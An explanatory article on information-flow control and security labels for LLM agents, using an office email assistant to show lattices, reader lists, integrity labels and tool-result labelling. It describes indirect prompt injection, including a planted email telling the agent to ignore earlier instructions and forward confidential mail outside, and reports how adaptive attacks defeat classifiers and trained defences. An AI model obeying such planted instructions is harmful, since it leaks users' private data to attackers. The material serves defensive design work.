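# Taint Tracking and Security Labels in LLM Agents

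## Why agents need labels on their data

An LLM agent is a program in which a large language model (LLM) chooses actions, such as reading a mailbox or sending a message, and ordinary software carries them out. Because the agent acts on text from many sources, it has two security problems. Text from an outsider can steer its actions, and it can send private information from one source to someone who should not have it.

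Label tracking is a defence against both. The software around the model attaches a label to each piece of data, recording who may read it and whether an untrusted party may have written or influenced it. The software carries these labels along as the agent works and checks them before any action with serious effects. Security engineers call the general technique information-flow control. When it is applied to a running program, they call it taint tracking, because data from a restricted source taints whatever the program makes from it.

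### The agent loop

Developers give the model tools, which are functions such as "read emails" or "send message", and describe them in the prompt. The model cannot run the tools itself. It only produces tokens, the word fragments that LLMs read and write, and the surrounding application determines from their structure whether they are an answer for the user or a request to call a tool. The application can then grant or refuse the request. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf et al., 2025) describes the resulting cycle, the agent loop, as a growing list of messages, each marked with the role of whoever produced it.

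Suppose an assistant handles email for an office worker called Alex. Its list of messages opens with a system message, in which the developer sets out how the assistant should behave. Next comes a user message, in which Alex asks it to deal with the unanswered emails in the inbox. The application sends both messages to the model, which returns an assistant message requesting the email-reading tool. The application runs the tool, appends the emails to the list as a tool message, and queries the model again with all the messages so far. The next assistant message might request a reply to somebody, and the next tool message then confirms that the reply was sent. The cycle ends when the model returns an assistant message with no tool request, and the application shows that message to Alex. The planner is the part of the agent that chooses each next step, and it includes the main model.

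At every turn, the application combines the whole list of messages into a single string, where only tags around the text mark each message's role. Developers train models to give system messages priority over user messages and to treat tool results as information, not instructions, but no mechanism enforces this ranking.

In December 2025, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) compared prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into an input such as a web form and the database runs them. Developers can prevent this by passing the command and the typed values to the database separately. LLMs enforce no such boundary between instructions and data inside a prompt, according to the NCSC's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*. The agency's researchers therefore think developers may never eliminate prompt injection as completely as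 they can SQL injection, Computer Weekly reported in *NCSC warns of confusion over true nature of AI prompt injection*.

*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) measured how role tags affect a model's internal representation of text. The researchers trained probes, simple classifiers that read the model's internal activations, on identical web text wrapped in different tags, so that the probes could learn only the effect of the tag. They then ran the probes on a short conversation about gardening. On average, the probes gave the model's own reasoning an 85% probability of being reasoning with the correct tags, 83% with no tags, and 85% with the entire conversation wrapped in user tags. The style of the text had more influence than the tags the application had given it. This case study used one open model, gpt-oss-20b, though the researchers report the same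 pattern in others. Greater confusion also went with more successful attacks. Across 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where the probes measured the least confusion to 70% where they measured the most.

An attacker exploits this weakness through indirect prompt injection, hiding instructions in data that the agent will read, such as an email or a web page. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models. Attacks succeeded against every model, with success rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Developers cannot simply wait for more capable models, because greater capability alone did not make models more resistant on *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark covering 19 models.

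### Two failures in one inbox

Suppose Alex's inbox holds three emails. One is from Priya and contains a confidential preview of the quarterly sales figures. Another is from Marco, a curious colleague who isn't allowed to see the figures yet. Both emails are taken from an example in Microsoft's *Information-flow control*. The third is from an outsider and contains a planted instruction of the kind Costa and colleagues describe, which tells the agent to ignore its earlier instructions and forward the top email in the mailbox to an outside address.

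If the planted instruction works, the planner requests the message-sending tool with Priya's email as the content and the outsider as the recipient. The request has the same form as any legitimate one, so an application without further checks executes it. The outsider only needs to know Alex's email address and doesn't have to break into anything.

Without the outsider's email, the agent still reads Priya's and Marco's messages, and both are in the same prompt when it drafts its replies. If Marco has asked how the quarter is going, a helpful answer includes the sales figures, and the agent sends it. A filter for malicious text would find nothing, because there was no attack. Microsoft's rule of thumb for designers covers both cases: anything an agent can do at the user's request, it can also do through a model's mistake or on an attacker's instructions.

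Simon Willison, a software developer, coined the phrase "lethal trifecta" for an agent that has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. Alex's assistant has all three, but the leak to Marco needs no hostile content. Infosecurity Magazine's *Infosecurity Europe* (2026) reports that Ariel Fogel, a researcher at the security vendor Pillar Security, considers the trifecta a helpful heuristic but not a complete defence, because some attacks work with only two of the properties.

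### Label, propagate, check

Microsoft divides label tracking into three steps. The first is to label data as it enters. When the email tool returns its results, Priya's message carries a confidentiality label listing its permitted readers, Alex and Priya. The label on Marco's message lists Alex and Marco. The outsider's message carries an integrity label that marks it as untrusted.

The second step is to propagate the labels. Anything the agent derives from several sources takes on the restrictions of all of them. If a draft is based on Priya's email and Marco's, only people allowed to read both emails may read the draft, which here means only Alex. Likewise, anything the planner produces after reading the outsider's email counts as untrusted, even if the email had no effect on the output. The rule is deliberately cautious because software generally cannot determine which parts of a prompt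 influenced a model's output, so by default every part is treated as an influence.

The third step comes just before each tool call. A policy engine, which is ordinary code, compares the labels with the tool's rule and allows the call, blocks it or asks a person. Two rules cover the inbox. The first permits a consequential action (a call with an effect worth protecting, such as a sent message or a payment) only if no untrusted data influenced it, which stops the forwarded email. The second permits data to go only to people its label lists as readers, which stops the reply to Marco.

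Neither rule can replace the other. Costa and colleagues point out that with the readers rule alone, an injection can still steer the agent, although the rule limits the damage by preventing forbidden disclosures. The integrity rule alone would allow the reply to Marco if Alex's company treats mail between colleagues as trusted.

The scheme is also blunt because the software never tries to recognise an attack. Once the prompt contains any outsider's email, even an innocent one, the integrity rule as stated blocks every later send, including a harmless thank-you to Priya. Labels tend to grow more restrictive as an agent works, until they block useful actions. This is known as label creep, and much of the design effort in this field goes into containing it.

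### Why the check belongs outside the model

A prompt injection manipulates the model's judgement, and an attacker can do the same to a safeguard that asks a model whether an action looks safe. The policy engine reads only labels and the details of the requested call, and the outsider's email cannot change its own label, however persuasive it is. The same labels and request always produce the same decision. The agent loop already has a place for this check, because the model only requests tool calls and the application must execute them.

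Many deployments instead ask a person to approve each risky action. Microsoft objects that this scales poorly and wears down the vigilance it depends on. With labels, the application can ask only in cases that matter, such as when a reply would show Priya's figures to someone new, and can tell Alex exactly whose data is about to go where.

Two other kinds of defence, trained resistance and injection classifiers, lower the odds of a successful attack without ruling it out. Trained resistance teaches the model itself to ignore instructions in tool results, while a classifier is a separate model that screens those results. Both tend to look best against fixed lists of known attacks. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, adapted their attacks to 12 published defences, including trained models and classifiers, and beat most of them more than 90% of the time, although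 the majority had originally reported success rates near zero. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDojo*, gave their attacker only a count of successes and six rounds of rewriting, and still raised the success rate against the classifier PIGuard from 0% to 28% on an agent running GPT-4o-mini. Adjusting a classifier's threshold may only trade one failure for another. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) gives an example of a detector that passes almost every injected output when tuned to keep false alarms rare. Recent training does considerably better. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, held six adaptive attacks to average success rates of 2.92% and 3.75% on two models. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) puts an attacker's chance of success within 15 attempts at 2.0%, against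 20.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, using attacks that had transferred well between models. It also reports that an adaptive attacker with 200 attempts per scenario succeeded at least once in 13 of 40 coding scenarios, or 4 of 40 with extra screening. In 129 browser scenarios with the strongest safeguards and ten attempts each, no attack succeeded. These results are impressive, but they are the developer's own figures and measure success rates only for particular attackers with a limited number of attempts, whereas an outsider can send Alex as many emails as he likes.

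A label check gives a firmer guarantee if the labels and policies are right. Ma and colleagues argue that rewording an attack cannot defeat CaMeL and ROPE, two defences that track information flow, if their policies are correct. CaMeL was the most effective defence they tested, but on four of the five models it also reduced the agent's ability to complete ordinary tasks the most. Costa and colleagues found that, with suitable policies, their system stopped every injection in AgentDojo, a standard suite of simulated agent tasks, but it allowed practical attacks when they turned the policy checks off. If the email tool wrongly marked the outsider's message as trusted, the integrity rule would allow the forwarded email, and even a simple attack would succeed.

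### What the defender has to trust

A threat model sets out assumptions about what an attacker can and cannot tamper with. The usual one for agents treats the user, the system prompt, the planner's model and the code that implements the tools as trusted, and the data the tools return as untrusted. Published versions differ slightly. Costa and colleagues explicitly add tool descriptions to the trusted parts, while Ma and colleagues add the runtime that executes tool calls and whatever defence the operator has installed.

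Trusting the model here means assuming only that nobody has tampered with it. The checks exist because an email may still mislead the model, or the model may make mistakes on its own. In Alex's case, the defender trusts the email tool to report correctly who sent each message, but does not trust the message's content.

The attacker can plant text wherever outsiders can write and can observe the effects of some tool calls, such as a web search that may show up in a site's visitor statistics. Costa and colleagues assume that the attacker cannot directly watch the model's queries and responses, and they leave out side channels such as timing. They also exclude hostile users and tools with malicious code, so a defender who worries about either needs additional protections. They treat the agent's final answer to the user as inconsequential by default, so a planted email could still distort the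 summary that Alex reads, even where it cannot cause a message to go out.

### Origins

The idea is much older than LLMs. Denning's *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (1976) arranged security classes in a lattice, an ordered structure that determines how the restrictions on two sources combine. A 1977 follow-up, *Certification of Programs for Secure Information Flow*, described a check that could prove that a program's supposedly non-confidential results did not depend on confidential input, and that was simple enough for most existing compilers. Later systems tracked data while programs ran. Costa and colleagues cite web browsers and TaintDroid, a tracker for Android phones, as examples that followed only direct flows of data because stricter guarantees would have blocked too much. For LLMs, Willison proposed the Dual LLM pattern in 2023, in which a second model without tools handles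 untrusted text for the planning model. In 2024, Siddiqui and colleagues introduced a way to identify which messages had influenced a model's response, so that the response need not inherit every label in the prompt. Several complete agent designs followed in 2025, including CaMeL, Prompt Flow Integrity and FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft.

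## Choosing the labels: who may read and who may have written

Most agent designs still arrange their labels in a lattice, as Denning did in 1976, and the designer has to choose which labels to include. If there are too few, the software cannot block a leak without also blocking ordinary work, but someone has to keep every added label accurate.

### Order and join

The labels in a lattice have a partial order, written ⊑. *a* ⊑ *b* means that label *b* is at least as restrictive as label *a*, so data labelled *a* may flow anywhere that accepts data labelled *b*. For every label, *a* ⊑ *a*. If *a* ⊑ *b* and *b* ⊑ *a*, then *a* and *b* are the same label, and if *a* ⊑ *b* and *b* ⊑ *c*, then *a* ⊑ *c*. The order is partial because some labels can't be ranked against each other. For example, a file for the sales team and a file for the lawyers are both more restricted than a public file, but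 neither is more restricted than the other.

The join of two labels, written *a* ⊔ *b*, is the least restrictive label that is at or above both. A label that let no one read the data would also be above both, but it would make the agent useless. In some partial orders, some pairs of labels have no join. Suppose the only labels above "sales" and "legal" are "board" and "auditors", and neither of those is above the other. A summary of a sales file and a legal file could take either label, and the software would have no rule for choosing. The designer can fix this by adding a label, "sales and legal", above "sales" and "legal" and below both "board" and "auditors". Adding a top label above all the others then gives "board" and "auditors" a join as well.

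In a full lattice, every pair of labels also has a meet, the most restrictive label at or below both. Costa and colleagues point out that their system never needs meets, so a join semi-lattice, which guarantees only joins, is enough.

Joins give the same result in any order and however often a label recurs, so the software can keep one running label for everything the model has read and join each new label into it. *APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026), which presents a system that helps agents recover from blocked actions, proves this for its own labels. It also proves that in a finite lattice the running label can change only finitely many times, because every change makes it more restrictive.

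### Two levels of secrecy and two of trust

The simplest confidentiality lattice has two labels, L for public data and H for secret data, with L ⊑ H. The join of L and H is H, so anything based partly on secret data is secret. The simplest integrity lattice also has two, T for trusted and U for untrusted, with T ⊑ U. The join of T and U is U, so a single untrusted source makes the result untrusted.

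The order ranks labels by how much they restrict the agent, so untrusted data goes at the top, even though security engineers call trusted data "high integrity". Alex's assistant may use trusted data for anything, while untrusted data may go into a summary but may not decide where a payment goes. Similarly, public data can go into a secret file, but secret data cannot go onto a public page. With untrusted at the top, one join operation handles both integrity and confidentiality.

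Some systems order the labels differently. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) follows two older models, Bell–LaPadula for secrecy and Biba for integrity, and puts trusted data at the top. When it combines two values, it takes the join of their confidentiality labels and the meet of their integrity labels. Kravchenko and colleagues put the most restrictive labels at the bottom and use meets throughout. *GIF* (2026), which labels individual tokens, uses Low for untrusted data and High for secret data, so a forbidden flow runs from Low to High for integrity and from High to Low for confidentiality. The convention doesn't change any of the decisions, but a developer who copies a rule from one system into another has to check how each one orders its labels.

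### Lists of readers and writers

A richer confidentiality label lists the people who may read the data. The join of two labels is the intersection of their lists. If A, B and C may read one document and B, C and D may read another, only B and C may read a text based on both. Removing readers from a list makes the label more restrictive and moves it higher in the order. The list of everyone, which marks public data, is at the bottom, and the empty list, for data that nobody may read, is at the top.

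For Alex, Priya and Marco alone there are eight possible lists. {Alex, Priya} and {Alex, Marco} have no ranking, since each admits someone the other leaves out. Their join is

{Alex, Priya} ⊔ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}.

This is the label on the draft that the assistant may not send to Marco. Microsoft also describes a variant in which Priya copied Marco on her email. Her message is then labeled {Alex, Priya, Marco}, the join with Marco's message is {Alex, Marco}, and the assistant can answer him without asking anyone. The join excludes Priya because the draft also draws on a message that Marco sent only to Alex.

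For integrity, the label can list everyone who may have written the data, and the join is the union. If A, B and C could have written one document and B, C and D another, all four could have contributed to a text based on both. Reader lists need a different join because a new source can only remove permitted readers, while it can only add possible writers. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) applies the same idea to websites. When an agent fetches a page from phony.com, the site's name is added to the integrity label, and the agent gets an error if it later tries to write to a destination that only the user may influence.

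Writer lists allow rules that require different groups of writers, which a plain trusted-or-untrusted label cannot express. For example, Alex's company could let the assistant change his calendar if all the possible writers are employees, but make a payment only if they all work in finance. If every rule uses the same list of approved writers, two levels are enough. The software marks data T when all its possible writers are on that list, and the union of two writer lists stays within the approved list exactly when both lists do. Two levels are also enough for secrecy when only one audience matters, such as the general public.

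### Secrecy and trust together

Because secrecy and trust are independent, most systems give each piece of data a pair of labels. The pairs form a product lattice, in which one pair is at or below another only if both of its parts are at or below the other's. The software joins each part separately. The product of the two simple lattices has four labels. The lowest is (T, L), trusted and public data, which the agent can use freely. The highest is (U, H), untrusted and secret data, which is the most restricted. Neither of the other two, (T, H) and (U, L), ranks above the other, and their join is (U, H). An agent that reads a secret report from a trusted source (T, H) and then an untrusted public web page (U, L) therefore ends up at (U, H).

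Microsoft illustrates the danger of that top label with a coding assistant on GitHub. A malicious user opens a public issue asking for information from a private repository. Once the assistant has read both the issue and the repository, its context is untrusted and private, and the policy forbids it to post publicly. An assistant that works only on public repositories, or only on private ones, never reaches that combination, so the policy doesn't interrupt its work.

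A suitable product for Alex's inbox combines reader lists with the two levels of trust. If his company trusts mail between colleagues, and the email tool counts a message's sender and recipient as its readers, the labels are as follows.

| Data | Integrity | Permitted readers |
|---|---|---|
| Priya's sales figures | T | {Alex, Priya} |
| Marco's question | T | {Alex, Marco} |
| The outsider's email | U | {Alex, the outsider} |
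| Anything based on all three | U | {Alex} |

A tool's policy can also be a point in the product lattice. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) permits a call only if its labels are at or below the points the policy sets. For the integrity rule, the first part of the point is "trusted" and the second is the highest secrecy level, so any secrecy is acceptable. For the readers rule, any integrity is acceptable and the second part is the list of recipients. Designers can add further parts to the product. Costa and colleagues, for example, add one for a value's type, which limits how much information the value can carry.

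### Why a ladder of levels is not enough for an inbox

Many organisations grade documents by sensitivity, and some agent software grades data in the same way. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced experimental label tracking in Agent Framework, the company's toolkit for building agents. The labels have the usual two levels of trust and three ordered levels of secrecy: public, private and user_identity. According to Microsoft's documentation, private covers internal business data, and user_identity covers personal details, credentials and other secrets belonging to one user. When the software combines data, the result takes the highest secrecy level of its sources. A developer can set a cap on each tool that sends data out, and the software refuses a call if the context's secrecy level is above the cap.

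On this ladder, Priya's figures, Marco's question, and any draft based on them are all private. If the developer caps the message-sending tool at private, the assistant can send the figures to Marco. If the cap is public, the assistant cannot even answer Marco about his own message. Raising the figures' label to user_identity under a private cap would keep them from Marco, but it would also stop the assistant from discussing them with Priya.

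More levels would not solve the problem, even if the developer could set a different cap for each recipient. On any ladder, one of the two emails must be at or below the other. If Priya's figures are at or below Marco's question, Marco can receive them, because his cap has to admit his own message. If they are above it, the developer can keep them from Marco by setting his cap below them. But Priya's cap has to admit her own figures, so it also admits Marco's private question to Alex. A ladder can therefore protect at most one of the two emails from the other colleague. Reader lists can protect both, because neither {Alex, Priya} nor {Alex, Marco} has to rank above the other.

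A ladder works well when there is only one boundary. Microsoft's example for Agent Framework is an assistant that sorts bug reports and posts public comments. The danger is that a file with passwords ends up in a comment. Limiting the commenting tool to public data prevents that, and nobody has to list who may read the file.

### What reader lists cost

Reader lists need much more information, because the software has to know who can read each source and recognise the same person in different systems. Microsoft's examples identify people by user ID. Before the agent posts to a channel in Teams, the company's chat program, the example policy fetches the current list of members and compares their IDs with the readers on the label. Groups such as "the sales team" need a similar lookup because their membership changes. Kravchenko and colleagues let an operator register a resolver, a piece of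 code that looks up a group's members in a directory. The operator has to trust the resolver, because if it wrongly includes Marco in a group, the check will let him see the group's data.

Lists also go out of date. Suppose the assistant reads a file in a shared folder and copies the folder's reader list into the label. If the company later removes Marco from the folder, the old label still lets him receive the contents, and if it adds a colleague, the old label keeps her out. Email is easier because a message's recipients don't change once Alex has received it.

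GitHub switched from lists to lookups within a week. Pkg.go.dev's *ifc* (2026) shows that on 11 May 2026 the confidentiality field in GitHub's label package was a list. In the next version, documented there on 18 May, the field holds a single word, "public" or "private". For data from a private repository, "private" stands for the people who can read that repository, and the client software looks them up on GitHub only when data is about to leave. This keeps the labels short and the set of readers current. But the word doesn't identify the repository, so the client must track the data's origin separately. Otherwise data from two private repositories has the same label, and the problem of the ladder returns.

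Even accurate reader lists can shrink too quickly to be useful. Once the assistant has read both Priya's and Marco's emails, only Alex may read its context, so the readers rule blocks it from sending Priya a thank-you note written in that context. The ladder, with a private cap, would allow the message. Reader lists are most useful when the software also keeps data from different people separate, so that a reply to Priya doesn't have to inherit the restrictions on Marco's email.

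### Recording where each value came from

Some systems keep a fuller record for each value instead of a single point in a lattice. CaMeL, as Girrens and Wang describe it, stores each value's origin and permitted recipients, and each tool has its own policy over this information. A policy can then relate one value to another. For example, it might let the assistant send a reply only to the sender of the email it is answering. A fixed label can't express this rule, because the permitted address is different for each email. A payment tool's policy could likewise accept an account number from the company's supplier records but not from the calendar, even though both are equally trusted.

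Girrens and Wang object that the guarantee now depends on each tool's policy being correct and complete. Their own system applies the same rule everywhere: data may go only to a destination cleared for its secrecy, and may influence only a destination that accepts its level of trust. The operator still has to set the levels for each tool, but there is less custom logic to get wrong. The two approaches differ mainly in their policies, since lists of origins and readers also form lattices, with union and intersection as their respective joins. Custom policies are worth the extra work where a rule depends on how specific values relate to each other.

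### Choosing for a given agent

The destinations are the best place to start. For each tool that sends data out, the designer can ask who will see the data and whether any of those people have secrets from one another. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) argues that three classes are necessary and sufficient for its threat model: one person's sensitive records, the agent's working memory after it has read them, and everyone else. That argument holds only when there is one person to protect. An assistant that handles mail from several colleagues has several people to protect, so it needs reader lists or something equivalent.

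Two integrity levels, trusted and untrusted, are usually enough. Kolluri and colleagues combine them with reader lists in their experiments and consider rules over that combination sufficient for most practical situations. It is harder to decide how to label mail from people who are neither the user nor strangers, such as coworkers. If Alex's company marks coworkers' mail as trusted, anyone who breaks into Marco's account can steer the assistant, but if it marks that mail as untrusted, the assistant needs approval to act on an ordinary request from Priya. Kravchenko and colleagues allow a chain of trust levels, so a designer could add a middle level for coworkers, whose emails might lead to a calendar entry but not to a payment.

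The tools must also be able to supply the labels. A mail server has the recipients of each message, but an old company database may record only that its contents are internal. The agent can still use reader lists throughout, because each level of a ladder can be written as a list. Public becomes the list of everyone, internal the list of all employees, and personal the list containing only Alex. An operator can start with those three lists and add more precise ones for email, where the recipients are known. Switching from a ladder to reader lists later is harder, because a label that records only "private" doesn't include the readers' names.

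## Labelling what tools return

The software has to label a tool's result before the planner reads it. The system that holds the data often already has the facts needed to label it, such as who received a message or whether a repository is public. If the system doesn't pass those facts on as labels, a developer has to write code to work out the labels, or the agent uses a default label.

### One email, from coarse labels to fine

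The developer also decides how much data each label covers. A label can cover everything a tool ever returns, one result, one email in that result, or one field of the email, such as its subject. Finer labels permit more actions, provided the software can show the planner some parts of a result and withhold others. For Alex's inbox, with T for trusted and U for untrusted, the differences are as follows.

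| One label per | Labels on Alex's mail | What the assistant can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | Always U, {Alex} | Summarise the mail for Alex |
| Result | Whole inbox: U, {Alex}. A search that finds only Priya's email: T, {Alex, Priya} | Reply to Priya after that search |
| Email | Priya's: T, {Alex, Priya}. Marco's: T, {Alex, Marco}. The outsider's: U, {Alex, the outsider} | Fetch the whole inbox, read only Priya's email and reply to her |
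| Field | As above, except that the outsider's address and arrival time are T | Reply to the outsider and quote his message without reading it |

A label on the tool has to fit the least trusted email the tool could return, so even searching for Priya's emails stops the assistant from replying to her. Labelling each email separately solves that problem, but the assistant still can't do anything with the outsider's email except set it aside.

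Labelling each field of an email separately helps because different parties write different fields. Costa and colleagues point out that mail servers can authenticate a sender's address with DMARC, a standard for checking that a message comes from the domain it names, and that senders can't tamper with some system-generated timestamps. The outsider writes the subject and body. The planner can therefore read the address and arrival time, while the software replaces the subject and body with a hidden variable, a name that stands in for the content. A policy for sending messages can require a trusted recipient and still allow untrusted text in the message. If the assistant handles the outsider's email before it reads any colleague's, it can send him a standard acknowledgement with his text quoted underneath. If the whole email had one label, his address would be untrusted too, and the policy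 would block the reply.

Labelling a sender's address as trusted means that the address is genuine, but its owner may still be dishonest. DMARC checks the domain, so an outsider with his own domain can choose whatever comes before the @ sign. The sender can also set the display name to any text. Careful labelling code would mark the display name as untrusted and take the email's timestamp from the receiving server, because the sender's software writes the Date header.

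Even a field that cannot contain instructions can influence the agent. In one banking task that Costa and colleagues ran, the agent had to change a password if it found a suspicious transaction. The planner saw the amounts and dates, which had trusted labels, but not the untrusted subject lines. It judged a large payment suspicious and changed the password, which the policy allowed. In a real bank account, anyone who sends a payment chooses its amount, so a developer has to consider what an outsider could make the agent do just by choosing a number.

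Labelling each part of a tool's output separately is useful only if the software can keep the parts separate. GitHub's tool server for agents attaches one joined label to a whole list of search results. According to the label package's documentation on pkg.go.dev, this is because the results arrive as one block of text, and once they are in the agent's context, the agent can copy them anywhere together. A "public" label on one result might cause the software to release text that had arrived alongside private data.

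### Labels in the agent's own code

FIDES treats a structured result as a tree, with the whole result at the root and its fields as branches. Each node's metadata can hold a label that applies to everything beneath that node. If a tool returns an inbox, for example, a developer can label the whole inbox, each email, or each field of an email.

In their experiments, Costa and colleagues attached the labels with wrapper functions, which label data as a tool reads it. Some wrappers are specific to one tool. Others are generic, such as those that give every item in a list the same label or join the labels of everything in a container. The wrappers labelled fields only one level down, so a record nested inside another record got a single label. For example, if an email contained an attachment stored as a record, the attachment's file name, author and contents would share one label.

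Microsoft's Agent Framework checks three places for a label in a fixed order, starting with each item in the result. Microsoft gives the example of a tool that reads a GitHub issue (a bug report or request posted to a repository). The tool's code marks every issue as untrusted, because the developer doesn't control who writes them, and as public or private to match the repository. It puts the title, body and author's name into a single item, so the planner can't get the author's name without also getting the untrusted body. A developer who wanted finer labels could return the three as separate items.

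If the items have no labels, the framework uses an integrity label declared on the tool. This suits a tool that fetches web pages, since all its results are untrusted. If the tool has no declared label either, the result takes the combined label of the call's inputs. That works for a tool that only transforms data, because a summary of untrusted text should be untrusted. But a tool that brings in new data may return untrusted content in response to a trusted request. Alex's request to fetch his unanswered emails is trusted, so this rule would label the outsider's email as trusted too.

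### Labels sent with the data

With wrappers, every agent's developer has to work out labels for the same popular tools. Each tool's provider could instead do that work once and send the labels with the data. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tools, has a `_meta` field where either side can put extra information. Microsoft puts labels there in both tool requests and tool results, and software that doesn't understand them can ignore them.

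Each label has an address written in JSONPath, a notation for pointing to part of a structured message. In a result from Alex's mail server, `$` would refer to the whole result and `$.emails[2].body` to the body of the third email. A label on an email applies to all its fields except those with their own labels, and a container without a label gets its label from its contents. So a list containing the outsider's email would count as untrusted even if the list itself had no label.

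Requests can carry mixed labels too. In Microsoft's example, an agent asks to post a message in a Teams channel. The request as a whole is untrusted and public, but the message text is trusted and has two permitted readers. The policy engine can determine from these labels that untrusted data may have influenced the decision to post, and that the text has a restricted audience.

For servers that send no labels, Microsoft offers a gateway that sits between the agent and the server and adds them. A developer still has to write a labelling function for each tool. It takes less work to infer labels from annotations that many MCP tools already have. One annotation, `openWorldHint`, marks a tool that interacts with the outside world. Microsoft suggests labelling the results of such tools as untrusted, and the results of any tool that requires a login as private. Alex's email tool would get the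 right secrecy label, because it needs his login, but its integrity label might be wrong. A developer could reasonably mark the tool as closed-world because it contacts only the company's mail server, and the outsider's email would then not be labelled untrusted.

### When nobody has supplied a label

The Agent Framework treats unlabelled tool results as untrusted and public by default, though developers can change this setting. Microsoft's documentation describes both this default and the rule about combining inputs as the fallback for a tool that declares nothing, so developers should test which one applies to their tools.

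With this default, a missing label makes the agent more restricted on integrity but less restricted on secrecy, so Microsoft's claim that a tool the developer forgot to label "fails closed rather than open" is true only of integrity. In Microsoft's example of an assistant that sorts bug reports, the "private" label on a file of secrets keeps them out of a public comment. If the developer had forgotten that label, the default would have marked the secrets as public and the check would have allowed them into the comment.

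In Alex's case, an unlabelled email tool would leave Priya's figures labelled public. Only the integrity rule would then keep them from Marco, and it would stop the reply only because the software had wrongly labelled Priya's email untrusted. The framework also lets developers with a closed set of vetted tools change the default to trusted, in which case neither rule would stop the reply.

Setting the secrecy default to private would be safer. The drawback is that reading from any unlabelled tool, even a weather service, would stop the assistant from posting publicly. But a developer will notice a blocked post and can add the missing label, whereas a leak may go unnoticed.

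Content that doesn't come from a tool has a looser default. If it has no label, the framework treats it as trusted and public, on the assumption that the developer controls it. If a developer pasted the day's inbox into the opening prompt instead of fetching it through a tool, the outsider's email would therefore count as trusted and public unless the developer labelled it otherwise.

An empty result can also reveal sensitive information. If Alex's assistant searched his mail for a planned merger and found nothing, that could be useful to others, and Alex might not want them to know it. GitHub's code nevertheless labels an empty search result as public, because it contains no repository data.

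### When "private" does not mean trusted

Under GitHub's labels, as Microsoft describes them, files and issues from public repositories are public and untrusted, while those from private repositories are private and trusted. The reasoning is that anyone can propose changes to a public repository, but only collaborators can change a private one.

The rules on pkg.go.dev are more cautious. They follow the same reasoning for files and commits, but treat issues as untrusted even in private repositories. Build logs and security alerts are always untrusted, because logs can repeat text from downloaded packages and alerts may quote an attacker's code. Branch names and tags are trusted even in a public repository, because creating them requires write access. Draft releases, lists of collaborators and security alerts are private even when the repository is public.

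GitHub's tool server treats issues in private repositories as untrusted, but its workflow software treats them as approved. GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* describes how this software uses five levels of integrity to remove content from a tool's results before an agent sees it. Merged code has the highest level. The next level, "approved", covers content from a repository's owners, members and collaborators, and everything in a private repository. The remaining levels are for other contributors, strangers with no history, and blocked users.

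The right label depends on how text gets into the repository. If only employees write the issues, "approved" is reasonable. But if a support form turns customers' complaints into issues, outsiders can write to the repository without having access to it. Similarly, a collaborator who copies an open-source library into a private repository also brings in strangers' comments and documentation, which both systems would treat as trusted. The same problem arises in Alex's inbox if Priya forwards him the outsider's email. It arrives from a colleague's authenticated address, so a rule that marks colleagues' mail as trusted will also cover the planted instruction inside it.

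Labelling text by its author, as the workflow software does in public repositories, is more precise but still depends on who controls the account. GitHub Next acknowledges that if an attacker takes over a maintainer's account, the attacker's comments are still labelled "approved". Maintainers can also raise an outsider's issue to "approved" with a tag or a thumbs-up, and a maintainer's thumbs-down overrides that approval. This lets an agent work on useful reports from strangers once a person has read them.

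### Labelling web pages

Websites send no security labels, and they mix their own text with text from users and advertisers. Browsing agents often read a page through its accessibility tree, the outline of headings, links and buttons that browsers produce for screen readers. Kolluri and colleagues labelled this outline when they tested their agent, Prudentia, on WASP, a set of attacks on simulated GitLab and Reddit sites. They marked the site's buttons and text boxes as trusted. They marked users' posts as untrusted and replaced them with variables.

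The labelling was coarser than this description suggests. On one forum page from the test, the "Upvote" and "Downvote" buttons remained readable, but variables replaced the "Comments" heading and the name of the forum software as well as the planted instruction. The agent could still do its two tasks, upvoting a post and commenting on one, because neither required it to read the post. Finding the best-reviewed product in a shop would require reading some of the text that this labelling hides. No attack in the test succeeded, whereas attacks diverted an undefended agent in 14.6% to 61.1% of cases, depending on the model and site.

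*Prismata* (Villa, Tan and colleagues, 2026), a system from UC Berkeley, labels the parts of unfamiliar web pages. It is hard to tell what a web agent's action will do from the command alone, because the same click command can place an order or reply to a review, depending on the button. Prismata uses language models to work out what each part of the page is for, and it restricts what the models see because an attacker can manipulate them.

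A web page is a tree of nested elements. For each button, link or form field, Prismata gives a model the user's task and only the chain of elements from the top of the page down to that element. The model then decides whether the task requires the element. Suppose a shopper asks for a bow tie, and a malicious review contains an instruction to reset her password. The review isn't in the chain leading to the account settings, so it can't influence the model's decision to disable those settings.

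Sometimes the attacker's text is in the chain. A second check therefore goes down the chain one element at a time and assigns each element an origin: the site's developer, a user, a marketplace seller, or an external party such as an advertiser. The software fixes each label before the model sees the next element, and no element can be more trusted than the one that contains it. When the model reaches a cue such as the heading "Customer Reviews", everything below it counts as user content and the model reads no further. Prismata then removes outside content that the task doesn't need and makes the rest read-only. The final permission for an element *e* is the stricter of the two results:

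cap(*e*) = min(cap_gate(*e*), cap_Biba(*e*)).

Here "gate" means the check against the task, and "Biba" means the check of origins, which borrows from the Biba integrity model. Ordinary code enforces the permission and rejects any click on a disabled element.

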